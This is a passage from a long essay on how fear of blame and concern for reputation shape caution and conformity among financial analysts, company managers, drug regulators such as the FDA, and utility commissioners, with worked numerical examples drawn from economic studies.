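Yan's model offers a way to distinguish copying to protect a reputation from copying to learn. When experts draw on much the same information, the agreement of twenty is little more informative than one opinion, so someone who copies to learn should copy less. Someone protecting a reputation should copy more, because the overlap makes it worse to be the only one who is wrong. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* reports results that are, overall, consistent with the reputational motive.

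An award may also convince winners that they are good, which would justify trusting their own research regardless of what others thought of them. Winners may also have less need to follow others because they are better informed. Lu and Chen, studying a different question about analyst awards, found that brokerages gave winners more resources afterwards, and that winners' forecasts became more accurate for companies with no ties to the brokerage.

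*Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* compares analysts who became "all-stars" by placing third in their industry in the magazine *Institutional Investor*'s rankings with those who just missed. The all-stars became more optimistic. If Yan's winners did too, some of their new independence may have been optimism, and Hong and Kubik found that employers reward optimism.

By contrast, Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim found that all-stars herded no less than other analysts, according to Emory Business's *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011). They studied recommendations to buy or sell shares in 5,714 companies between 1993 and 2005. Yan's design is better for this question because it followed the same people through a change in reputation, while Jegadeesh and Kim compared different people. Still, their result means that a difference between stars and others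 is not easy to see in every kind of data.

Yan's finding is the opposite of what Lukyanov and Vlasova predict for respected experts. Their prediction holds only when failure becomes sufficiently more damaging as reputation rises, and an analyst's job may not meet that condition. Analysts make many forecasts, and one bad miss is unlikely to ruin a star analyst's reputation. Analysts also lack the safe option in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, where playing safe leaves no outcome to judge. Even a forecast that matches the consensus can be checked against the company's reported earnings. The award study offers little evidence about surgeons deciding whether to operate, because their position is different.

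### Status and conformity

Sociologists' "middle-status conformity" hypothesis is that people at the top of a profession feel secure enough to break with convention, those at the bottom have little to lose, and those in the middle conform to protect their place. Zwiebel predicts a similar pattern for managers, but he derives it from how precisely the market can judge them rather than from how secure they feel.

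Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019), in *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited*, argue that the tendency of middle-status people to conform most is a special case. They distinguish achieved status, which people earn by their work, from ascribed status, which they inherit from a group such as a nationality. They studied conductors of American symphony orchestras between 1918 and 1969, when audiences held German and Austrian conductors in particular esteem. The middle ranks conformed most among German and Austrian conductors but least among all the others.

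Prato and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group had to fear. A little-known conductor from Vienna could experiment because his origins gave him credibility, while an equally obscure American risked being marginalized further. Even a celebrated outsider felt that his position was precarious and avoided drawing attention to it.

If the same holds in finance, an award should not make all winners equally free to take risks. Winners from backgrounds the industry already respects might become bolder, while others might become more careful because they have more to lose and are no more secure than before. Yan's overall result could hide both reactions. Orchestras are very different from brokerages, but researchers could test this by grouping the winners by the prestige of their background.

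### Who loses when analysts conform

Investors seem to know that analysts herd. Jegadeesh and Kim found that share prices reacted more when a new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved towards it. Emory Business reports that upgrades away from the consensus raised prices by 2.15%, compared with 1.75% for upgrades towards it, while downgrades lowered prices by 4% and 2.4% respectively. Investors therefore give more weight to analysts who disagree, even though employers may be harder on those analysts if they are inexperienced.

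Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold forecasts were also more accurate than herding forecasts, and that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, had a better record or worked for a larger firm. But herders would not necessarily have done better by being bold. Analysts probably depart from the consensus when they have new information, and a herder who did so without any would be guessing.

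*Balancing Act* finds that when analysts had less access to private information about a company than their rivals, herding toward the consensus made their forecasts more accurate but less informative, since share prices reacted less to them. Herding by such an analyst helps a client who wants the most accurate number, but gives very little to one who already has the consensus and is paying for something the other analysts have missed.

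## Company managers choosing projects

Outsiders seldom hear about the projects that company managers turn down, so some of the best-known evidence about these decisions comes from asking managers about hypothetical projects.

### Twenty-three managers and their chief executive

In *Misbehaving* (2015), the economist Richard Thaler describes teaching 23 executives from a print media company, each of whom ran a separate division. He asked them to imagine an investment with a 50% chance of making $2 million and a 50% chance of losing $1 million. Only three would accept it. Thaler then asked the chief executive how many of the 23 projects he would want if their outcomes were independent, and he said all of them.

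Each project is worth $0.5 million on average, and the company would lose money on the full set only if seven or fewer succeeded.

| Projects accepted | Average profit | Chance of an overall loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | 12.5% | $3 million |
| 23 | $11.5 million | 4.7% | $23 million |

The managers' caution would therefore cost the company $10 million on average and make an overall loss more likely, but it would rule out a very large loss.

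*The "narrow framing" and "dumb principal" problem in corporate innovation*, an Enterprise Garage blog post about the book, gives the managers' reasons. A success might earn them a pat on the back or a bonus of up to three months' salary, but they would lose their jobs after a failure. If losing the job costs a manager a year's salary, G is 3 months' pay and L is 12, so the manager needs a chance of success of at least L/(G + L), or 80%. The company needs only a one-in-three chance to break even. If success and failure are equally likely, the manager should accept only if at most one failure in four leads to dismissal.

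The danger also depends on what the other managers do. If all 23 accepted, 11 or 12 would probably fail, and the chief executive could hardly dismiss half of his division heads. If only three accepted, a manager who failed would be easier to single out. Accepting is therefore a bold choice unless most managers do it, so managers who decide separately may all refuse a project they could safely accept together.

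Thaler blames the chief executive for creating these incentives. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, he says that chief executives often approve a gamble and then, when it fails, remember never having liked it. This is hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe after an event that they had foreseen it. He advises managers to get the boss's written agreement to the goals and assumptions before they start. This should help if the boss has misremembered, but not if the boss remembers the decision and wants somebody to blame.

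The story has limits as evidence. The managers raised their hands in front of their boss, and nobody checked whether the company dismissed people for failed projects. In a 2017 interview with Outlook Business, *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly*, Thaler recalled 22 managers and attributed the explanation about being fired to only one of them.

The divisions of a print media company are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently, since a fall in advertising would hurt them all. Suppose each project has a 65% chance of success in a good market and 35% in a bad one, and the two markets are equally likely. The average profit from all 23 is still $11.5 million, but the chance of an overall loss rises from under 5% to about 21%. The chief executive should probably still want the projects, but he would have more reason to hesitate.

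### Caution without fear of blame

The managers might have refused even if their jobs had been safe. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces excessive caution to narrow framing, the habit of judging each decision on its own. Narrow framing can fully explain the managers' refusal, even if they had no fear of blame.

Suppose everyone in the room, including the chief executive, felt a loss 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. A single project would then feel like a loss of $0.25 million (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 1), so each manager would refuse it. But the full set of 23 would feel like a gain of about $11.2 million, because an overall loss is so unlikely. Thaler asked the managers about one project and the chief executive about 23, so their answers could differ even if they had the same attitude to risk. Asking the chief executive about one project and each manager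 about 23 would have helped to separate the two explanations.

People refuse similar bets even when they have no employer to worry about. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) retells a story from the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, the same proportions as in Thaler's question. The colleague declined but said he would accept 100 such bets.

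Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler later put Samuelson's bet to other people. In a group of MBA students, 64% accepted a single bet, as did 43% of coffee shop visitors and 77% of undergraduates, compared with 13% of the media executives. Fear for their jobs could explain why so few executives accepted, but so could the much larger sums in their bet.

Many people also underestimate the benefit of repeating a bet. Benartzi and Thaler offered undergraduates a set of 150 small gambles for real money, with a 1 in 300 chance of losing overall. 49% accepted, and on average the students thought the chance of a loss was 1 in 4. After they saw a picture of the possible results, 90% accepted. Nobody had reassured them about blame, so the increase points to miscalculation.

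Caution also appears among employees choosing for themselves. Bhargava and Hyde (2023), in *Risk Aversion in the Field*, studied 20,133 employees at 18 large North American firms in a programme that rewarded only those who met a goal. Cautious choices lost employees an average of 46% of the potential rewards. Participants made similar choices in experiments that presented the options as simple financial lotteries, which suggests that the employees would have been cautious whatever their managers thought.

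The strongest sign that more than a dislike of losses affects managers is a 2012 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (2020) describes. The firm asked 1,500 managers about a $100 million investment that would either return $400 million or lose everything. The investment breaks even on average at a 75% chance of loss, but the managers would tolerate only 18%. If a dislike of losses alone explained their answer, they would have to weight each dollar lost almost 14 times as heavily as a dollar gained ((0.82 × 300) / (0.18 × 100)). A manager who cared only about reputation would give the same answer if a failure hurt it about 4.6 times as much as a success helped it, which is easier to believe.

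The surveyed managers were just as cautious about a $10 million investment as about a $100 million one. Ordinary risk aversion on the company's behalf should weaken as the stakes fall. The same level of caution could be due to blame, if being responsible for a failure carries a fixed penalty, or to narrow framing, if managers habitually judge gains and losses by their proportions.

Lovallo, Kahneman and two McKinsey consultants estimated the cost of managers' caution at one successful company. They compared its investments in a single year with the ones it would have made if managers had shared its chief executive's attitude to risk, and concluded that the company could have improved its performance by 32%. The estimate assumes that the chief executive's attitude was correct and that forecasts of each project's earnings were reliable.

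Forecasts are often too optimistic, as the title of Kahneman and Lovallo's paper, "Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts", implies. If managers know that an official 50% chance of success usually means one in three, Thaler's project is worth nothing on average, so they lose nothing by refusing it. Rasmusen notes that a company may deliberately set a stricter standard because employees who gain when projects are approved exaggerate the projects' value. A company that made its managers less timid without correcting their forecasts could approve bad projects.

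### Owners who can recognise bad luck

In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013) used data from 1991 to 1999 on 803 American companies to study whether fear of dismissal affects real investments. They asked whether companies innovate more when institutions, such as pension funds and mutual funds, own more of their shares, because they thought these owners might protect chief executives from losing their jobs through bad luck.

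The model resembles the earlier Bayesian example, except that the market pays managers according to their reputation. With the same numbers, a manager who never innovates earns 0.5 and one who succeeds earns 0.67. A manager who fails would earn 0.25 by staying, so he moves to another industry, where employers must judge his ability afresh, and earns 0.45 after the cost of moving. Since 60% of innovations succeed, innovating pays 0.58 on average (0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.45).

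Now suppose a large investor watches the project closely and learns how able the manager is. An able manager keeps the job and earns 1 even if the project fails, while a less able one loses the job and earns 0.45 elsewhere. The average rises to 0.725. The table shows the gain from innovating, compared with the 0.5 for doing nothing.

| Chance that an innovation succeeds | Gain without a watchful investor | Gain with one |
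|---|---|---|
| 80% if able, 40% if not | 0.08 | 0.225 |
| 40% if able, 20% if not | 0.015 | 0.225 |

The second row represents tougher competition, where more innovations fail because rivals copy more of them. A watchful investor makes a bigger difference in this case. Even without the investor, managers in this model expect to gain from innovating because they can leave for another industry. They hold back only when that gain is smaller than their personal cost of innovating, so the model describes weak incentives more than fear of failure.

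Aghion and colleagues compare this with the idea that owners force lazy managers to innovate. On that view, owners should matter less where competition is strong, because competition already puts pressure on managers.

The results favoured the career explanation. Companies with ten percentage points more institutional ownership had about 7% more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. At the average company, that is a rise from 176 to 188, although the median company had only 7. The link was stronger in competitive industries and where chief executives were easier to remove. Chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits if institutions owned more of the company.

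Institutions might simply buy shares in companies that are about to innovate. To address this, the study looked at companies that joined the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Institutions buy a company's shares when it joins, and the index's publisher says that adding a company is not an opinion on its prospects. Innovation increased after these purchases too. The test is not perfect, because funds that closely follow the index must buy the new shares, yet the study found no link between ownership by these funds and innovation. The effect would have to come from other funds that buy because investors compare their returns with the index.

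Companies with more institutional ownership were also more productive, which matters because more patents do not necessarily mean more value. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that protecting chief executives from bad luck encourages worthwhile risks, though it does not measure what managers believed about their chances of being dismissed.

### Managers shielded from takeovers

If managers are cautious because they fear losing their jobs, a law that makes them harder to remove might make them bolder. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers more difficult. In a hostile takeover, a buyer purchases a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them.

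State anti-takeover laws applied to companies based on where they were incorporated, which is often not where they operate. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), could therefore compare factories in the same state whose owners had different protection from takeovers. After the laws passed, protected companies paid higher wages. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell.

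Managers who no longer feared a takeover seem to have preferred an easy life. They closed fewer factories, which would have meant a fight with the workforce, and opened fewer, which would have meant a lot of work. Fear of blame for a failed factory might explain why they opened fewer, but it does not easily explain the higher wages.

Todd Gormley and David Matsa used the same kind of law to study risk directly in *Playing It Safe?* (2016). Protected managers took steps that made their companies' share prices less volatile and financial distress less likely. Some reduced risk by buying businesses that diversified the company, and share prices tended to fall when they announced these purchases. Those falls are better evidence of lost value than a survey can provide, because they reflect how investors valued the managers' caution.

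The reason for the caution is less clear. Career concerns could still favour safety, because protection from a takeover does not protect a manager whose company goes bankrupt. But Gormley and Matsa also conclude that larger shareholdings make managers more cautious. If managers were cautious only out of concern for their reputation, a larger share in the result should make them bolder. Those with most of their savings in the company also have a financial reason to avoid risk.

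Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry warned in 2018 against treating these takeover laws as a clean experiment. Courts and legislatures were changing other takeover rules at the same time, and some companies had lobbied for the laws that protected them.

The takeover studies seem to contradict Aghion and colleagues, since protection from takeovers made managers less active, while protection by institutional owners made them more innovative. The difference may be that institutional owners also watch managers. An owner who understands a project can keep an able manager who has had bad luck and still dismiss an idle one. An anti-takeover law protects both without helping anyone tell them apart.

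### Keeping failed projects alive

A manager who fears a visible failure has reason to avoid starting a risky project, but also to avoid stopping one. In August 1982, finance staff at Shugart, a maker of computer disk drives, recommended ending work on a new drive, but the head of the disk-drive division championed it and promised lower costs. Shugart abandoned the drive in 1983 after severe delays and cost overruns, long after computer makers had designed rival drives into their machines. The division head may have been protecting a reputation, or may just have believed in the drive.

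Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, show how the pressure to continue a project can grow. In their main model, a project earns small profits until something goes wrong, which happens only if the project is bad. The manager sees when this happens, but outsiders see only whether the project continues, so they think better of it the longer it lasts.

Suppose that each year the manager of a bad project has a 50% chance of discovering that it is bad, and stops it if so. If 50 of 100 projects are bad, managers will have stopped 25 after a year, leaving 50 good projects among the remaining 75. Outsiders now put the chance that a surviving project is good at 67%.

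| Years the project has lasted | Chance it is good, if half were good at the start | Chance it is good, if 80% were good at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% |
| 3 | 89% | 97% |

Only managers of bad projects stop, so when a manager stops, observers' estimate of the chance that the project is good falls to zero. A manager who gets bad news in the third year has more to lose than one who gets it in the first. Halac and Kremer prove that, when reputation matters enough, managers who get bad news after a certain date continue even though they know the project will lose money.

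The date comes sooner when projects are better on average, as the last column suggests. There are then fewer bad projects to hide, but the model implies that total waste still increases. This may be why banks keep lending to failing borrowers during booms. A bank learns little while a borrower keeps paying and a great deal when the borrower defaults, and it can hide the default by extending the loan. Raghuram Rajan proposed a similar explanation in 1994. According to Grenadier and colleagues, his evidence suggests that New England banks under-reported bad loans for much of 1988 and 1989, then admitted many of them together when outside events gave them an excuse.

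Halac and Kremer find that a public report on a project does more harm than good on average if it is sufficiently imprecise. A vague favourable report on a bank's loans, for example, raises the bank's reputation, so the bank has more to lose by admitting a bad loan. A perfectly accurate report would leave it nothing to hide. The result depends on managers learning from bad news. A public report always helps when they learn from good news, as an inventor waiting for a breakthrough does.

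Managers who delay ending weak projects until others end theirs can also exaggerate a crisis. Under assumptions that Grenadier and colleagues consider reasonable, a shock that forces managers to end 1% of projects leads to the end of 10%. Most of these are weak projects that the shock did not affect. The researchers point out that the shock can even be useful, because without an excuse managers would have kept these projects going longer.

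People also persist because they hate to waste what they have already spent, which is known as the sunk-cost fallacy. A change of manager partly separates this motive from concern for reputation, because the money has still been spent but the successor isn't to blame. Michael Weisbach found in 1995 that companies were more likely to sell off unsuccessful acquisitions around the time a new chief executive took over. This is consistent with concern for reputation, but boards may have hired some of the new chief executives to deal with the failures, and a new chief executive may also care less about money that somebody else spent.

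### Tolerating early failure

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso argued that to get someone to try new methods, a company should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for later success.

Suppose a known method succeeds half the time each year. A new method has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working, and a year's trial will show which. In the first year, the new method is less likely to succeed. But a manager whose trial fails can return to the known method, so the chance of success in the second year is 70% (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5). Trying the new method produces an average of 1.1 successes over two years, compared with 1.0 for staying with the known method.

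If a board dismisses managers after a bad first year, those who try the new method have a 60% chance of losing their jobs, compared with 50% for those who don't. Managers who want to keep their jobs will stay with the old method. If the board instead ignores the first year and rewards success in the second, trying the new method raises their chance of the reward from 50% to 70%. The board only has to excuse failure long enough for managers to use what they learned from it.

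Florian Ederer and Manso tested this in a 2013 experiment in which people ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Those paid a share of profits from only the last ten rounds explored more and found better strategies than those paid a share from all 20. The threat of early dismissal discouraged exploration, and compensation for dismissal reduced this effect. The researchers assigned the pay schemes at random, so the results cannot be due to bolder people choosing schemes that penalised early failure less.

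In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (2014), Xuan Tian and Tracy Yue Wang studied companies that had raised venture capital and later went public. They measured each investor's tolerance for failure by how long it had kept funding ventures that eventually failed. Companies with more tolerant investors were more innovative, especially where the risk of failure was high.

Tian and Wang ran several tests of whether patient investors choose companies with more inventive founders, and concluded that this did not explain their result. But their measure of tolerance may also capture investors who keep funding a doomed venture to hide a mistake. Halac and Kremer note that venture capital funds have reputations to protect when they raise money. Tian and Wang's sample also includes only companies that reached the stock market, so it omits what patient investors spent on ventures that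 closed after years of funding.

Too much protection can lead managers to overinvest. Rasmusen describes a model by Bengt Holmström and Joan Ricart i Costa in which managers are guaranteed that their pay will never fall. The guarantee removes their fear of revealing low ability, but it also lets them share in successes without sharing in failures.

A different remedy is to judge managers only on what they can control. Conversable Economist reports the suggestion that junior managers should get credit for finishing a project on time and according to plan, even if it makes no money. This would make them more willing to start a risky project and give them less reason to recommend stopping it halfway through.

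## Drug regulators and other public officials

A manager who turns down a good project loses the company money, but when a drug regulator turns down a good medicine, patients may die, probably without learning that it could have helped them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and critics have long accused it of excessive caution.

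*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, written by critics of the agency, argues that if the FDA approves a harmful drug, journalists can find the victims and trace their injuries to the decision, but if it rejects a beneficial one, nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. A mistaken approval also tends to be corrected, because doctors see what the drug does, whereas a rejected drug that nobody takes produces no new evidence in its favour. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* adds that a harmful approval exposes regulators to congressional investigations and to attacks from the media and patient groups.

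Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, distinguish two causes of caution that critics often treat as one. They argue that the FDA gives too much weight to harm from acting compared with harm from not acting, and that its desire to avoid blame makes this bias worse. Officials with this bias would be too cautious even if nobody could criticise them.

### How high to set the bar

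A company seeking approval for a drug normally runs a trial that compares patients who take it with patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment. Statisticians turn the difference between the groups into a score, and the drug conventionally passes if its score is above 1.96. Useless drugs score zero on average, but 2.5% of those tested should pass by chance.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) models trials of drugs that either have a modest benefit or cause only side effects. With 1,345 patients in each group, an effective drug scores 3.24 on average and passes the conventional threshold 90% of the time. The table applies the paper's assumptions to 1,000 drugs of each kind.

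| Bar for approval | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 (the convention) | 25 | 100 |
| 1.73 | 42 | 65 |
| 0.90 | 185 | 10 |

Changing the standard for approval reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. A larger trial can reduce both, but it takes longer, and patients go without an effective drug in the meantime.

The best bar depends on how much harm each mistake does. If half of the drugs tested are effective, the least harmful bar for a trial of a given size is:

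bar = m/2 − ln(R/A)/m

Here m is the average score of an effective drug, R is the harm to each patient from rejecting an effective drug, and A is the harm from approving a useless one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the last term is zero and the bar in this trial should be 1.62. A bar of 1.96 is right only if approving a useless drug does three times as much harm as rejecting an effective one.

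### Diseases for which the standard looks wrong

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated these harms from American data on death and disability. They measured R by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For A they used the average severity of adverse effects of medical treatment, 0.07. They then calculated the best combination of trial size and threshold for 25 leading causes of death.

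| Disease | Severity | Best risk of approving a useless drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.56% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

By this measure, the 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of the diseases and too lax for five: prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives slightly different figures, with a best threshold of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

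The finding that the standard is sometimes too lax applies to very large trials. If a prostate cancer trial has only 1,345 patients in each group, the formula above gives a best threshold of about 4.2%, which is looser than the standard. In a trial of that size, the 2015 estimates imply a threshold of at least 4% for all 25 diseases. The model therefore implies that drugs for milder diseases are usually tested on too few patients, not that they are approved too readily once the results are in.

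The case for much looser standards also depends on generous assumptions. In the model, rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the whole burden of a disease that the drug would have removed. Few cancer drugs are that effective. If a drug relieved only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, rejecting it would be about as harmful as approving an ineffective drug, and the best threshold in the 1,345-patient trial would fall from 18.5% to a little over 5%.

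Another assumption is that half of all tested drugs work, whatever the threshold. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) warns that a loose standard may attract unpromising drugs, and proposes a threshold of C/4R, where C is the cost of the trial and R is now the company's revenue from an approved drug. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval would bring in $1 billion. The company will run the trial only if it expects at least a 5% chance of approval. If useless drugs pass 1.25% of the time, as the proposed threshold allows, they can make up no more than a quarter of approvals. This rule would allow looser standards for drugs with expensive trials and small markets, regardless of the severity of the disease.

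A single standard for all diseases seems to give up some value, and the loss is probably greatest for fatal diseases with no good treatment. But the 2.5% figure is weak evidence that regulators act out of fear. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that clinical trials borrowed their usual error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing. A regulator might keep the figure because it is the convention, whether or not anyone would attack a change.

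### The FDA's reputation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has done the most to explain how reputation affects the FDA. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models how a regulator that neither seeks nor avoids risk decides when to stop reviewing a new drug. The regulator needs a reputation for protecting consumers, which brings public support, freedom from political attack and good recruits. Approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation, and withdrawing the drug afterwards would not fully repair it. The regulator also learns more about the drug each month it waits.

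Suppose the agency would gain 10 points of support by approving a safe drug and lose 40 by approving a dangerous one, and there is a 20% chance that the drug is dangerous. Approving it now would gain the agency 0 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40). If another year of study would show whether the drug is safe, waiting would gain 8 points on average (0.8 × 10), minus any support lost because of the delay. The agency should wait unless the delay would lose it more than 8 points.

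A regulator who cared only about patients would often wait too, so delay alone does not show that reputation has distorted the decision. The distortion arises because delay harms the patients who die waiting, but harms the agency only if somebody complains. Carpenter's model allows for this, because organised patients can make delay politically damaging for the agency.

Caution can also earn credit when people see what it prevented. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee's essay on Carpenter's 2010 history of the agency, retells the story of Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who declined to approve thalidomide. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. In July 1962 a Senate subcommittee that wanted stronger drug laws leaked the story to a newspaper. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and by October Congress had given the FDA power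 to demand evidence that drugs work. The harm prevented by rejecting a drug usually goes unseen, but in this case people could see what the drug had done in other countries.

The FDA has also lost standing after a drug proved dangerous. In 2004 critics accused it of responding too slowly to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. Asterisk reports that the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, though Vioxx cannot account for the whole fall.

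Concern for reputation can also make a regulator too lenient. *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* (2010), a short review of Carpenter's book, interprets his argument as implying that the agency is sometimes too strict and sometimes too loose. The direction of the error would then depend on whose criticism would most damage the agency's reputation at the time.

### When patients made delay visible

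If the FDA was cautious because the public rarely saw the victims of delay, it should have become less cautious once those victims drew attention to themselves. The AIDS epidemic came close to testing this. Economists had complained for years about the "drug lag", the tendency for new drugs to reach Europe before the United States, but they argued mainly from statistics. In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer told the agency in person that its delays would kill them. In October 1988, the activist group ACT UP held a large demonstration at FDA headquarters.

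The agency let some patients take experimental drugs when they had no alternative. It also began to approve some drugs after fewer trials or on the basis of surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as blood counts, that researchers expect to predict survival. In 1992 it formally created an accelerated approval route. According to Asterisk, Carpenter thinks the threat to the agency's moral reputation was far more powerful than the criticism over drug lag, though he sees the reforms as a skilful response and not a surrender. A person quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* says that regulators "didn't realize they were protecting people to death" until people with HIV made them aware of it.

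That book also describes the wider politics of the period, which makes it harder to credit the activists alone. Drug companies wanted quicker approval, and the Reagan administration wanted less regulation. The FDA had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, the same month that activists founded ACT UP.

Reviews also became faster because the FDA hired more people. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. Some of the earlier delay was therefore probably due to a shortage of staff, which makes slow approval a seriously flawed measure of fear of blame. However, staffing doesn't explain why the FDA also began to accept different kinds of evidence.

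In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for quicker reviews, which came with deadlines. A missed deadline is a visible failure, unlike a slow review with no due date. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter said that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches, and that "reputation turns out to be a very big incentive for agencies". According to Asterisk, a paper led by Carpenter linked the rush to meet deadlines with more safety problems after approval, but FDA staff disagreed with it. If Carpenter was right, the wish to avoid criticism had begun to push reviewers towards approving drugs too soon.

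### Aducanumab and after

The clearest sign that the FDA could err in this direction came in June 2021, when it approved aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found a benefit in one trial but not the other. When the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial was enough evidence that the drug worked, ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency approved it anyway, through the accelerated route, because the drug reduced deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain.

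Patient groups had campaigned for the drug, so the approval fits the idea that delay does more harm to officials' reputations when patients are visible. It also fits simpler explanations, such as that the officials may have believed removing amyloid would slow the disease. Congressional investigators later criticised the agency's unusually close collaboration with Biogen. Even the 5% threshold that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend for Alzheimer's would not settle how a regulator should interpret two trials with conflicting results.

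Whatever its motive for approving Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, the FDA was blamed for the decision. Three of its advisers resigned, Congress investigated, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid for the drug only for patients in trials. Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Fear of a visible mistake does not always stop regulators from approving a drug. In 2016, the director of the FDA's drug centre overruled staff to approve Exondys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, despite limited evidence of benefit.

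The FDA's recent decisions are harder to attribute to concern for its reputation. By Asterisk's account, staff cuts in 2025 removed an estimated 15% of its employees, and political leaders who distrusted the remaining staff overruled their decisions. That June, the FDA announced vouchers that would shorten some reviews from about a year to one or two months. In July, it asked the maker of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne, to stop shipments after patients died of liver failure, then allowed shipments to resume ten days later for boys who could still walk. Both the patients who had died and the boys waiting for treatment were highly visible, so visibility alone could not have determined the agency's decision.

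The FDA's statistical policy may be changing too. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) discusses draft guidance for companies on using Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with a starting estimate of how well the drug works. The draft treats that estimate as information from before the study, not as personal opinion. Regulators who accepted this could replace the assumption of even odds with earlier evidence about a particular drug. They would still have to decide how much harm a wrong approval does compared with a wrong rejection.

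### Law, harm and industry pressure

FDA reviewers may reject uncertain drugs because the law has, since 1962, required companies to show substantial evidence that their drugs work. But the law does not specify the 2.5% statistical threshold, and federal rules on life-threatening diseases direct the agency to take severity into account. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the published descriptions of the FDA's faster programmes did not mention adjusting the threshold to the disease. The law therefore better explains why the FDA demands good evidence than why it so often demands the same amount.

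Approving a bad drug may also do more harm than rejecting a good one. Patients are less willing to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once they can buy the drug, so a mistaken approval can make it harder to find out whether the drug works. A useless drug also takes money and patients away from better ones. The usual standard for approval implies that approving a bad drug does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is quite believable for a mild illness, but much less so for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little health left to lose.

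Pressure from industry would mostly lead regulators to approve drugs too readily, not too cautiously. POGO's *Drug Money* reports that some of the patient advocates whom the FDA invited to speak at its meetings had ties to drug companies. If companies pay advocates who complain about delay, the agency may hear about the victims of delay because treating them is profitable, not because there are many of them. It might still not hear about victims whose disease has few customers.

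It is hard to tell from approval times whether a regulator favours large companies. Large companies tend to get quick approval, but Carpenter shows that a neutral regulator would produce the same pattern, because it has less to learn about a company it already knows. This can happen even when the familiar company has a below-average safety record.

### Utility regulators and the fear of complaints

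To isolate the effect of blame, researchers need to compare officials who do the same job but have different reasons to care about criticism. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007; journal version 2009), Leaver found such officials on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in American states. When a company's costs fall, the commission can open a formal review to lower its prices or do nothing. An unnecessary review is expensive, and the company will complain loudly about it. If the commission wrongly does nothing, the company keeps quiet and customers go on paying too much.

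Leaver's model shows why this hurts some commissioners more than others. Suppose half of them are able and judge correctly 90% of the time whether costs have fallen, while the rest are right 60% of the time. If they all act on their judgement, observers will put the chance that a commissioner is able at 60% after a justified review, 20% after an unjustified one and 50% after no review. Consider commissioners who believe that costs have fallen:

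able commissioner's expected reputation = (0.9 × 60) + (0.1 × 20) = 56%

less able commissioner's expected reputation = (0.6 × 60) + (0.4 × 20) = 44%

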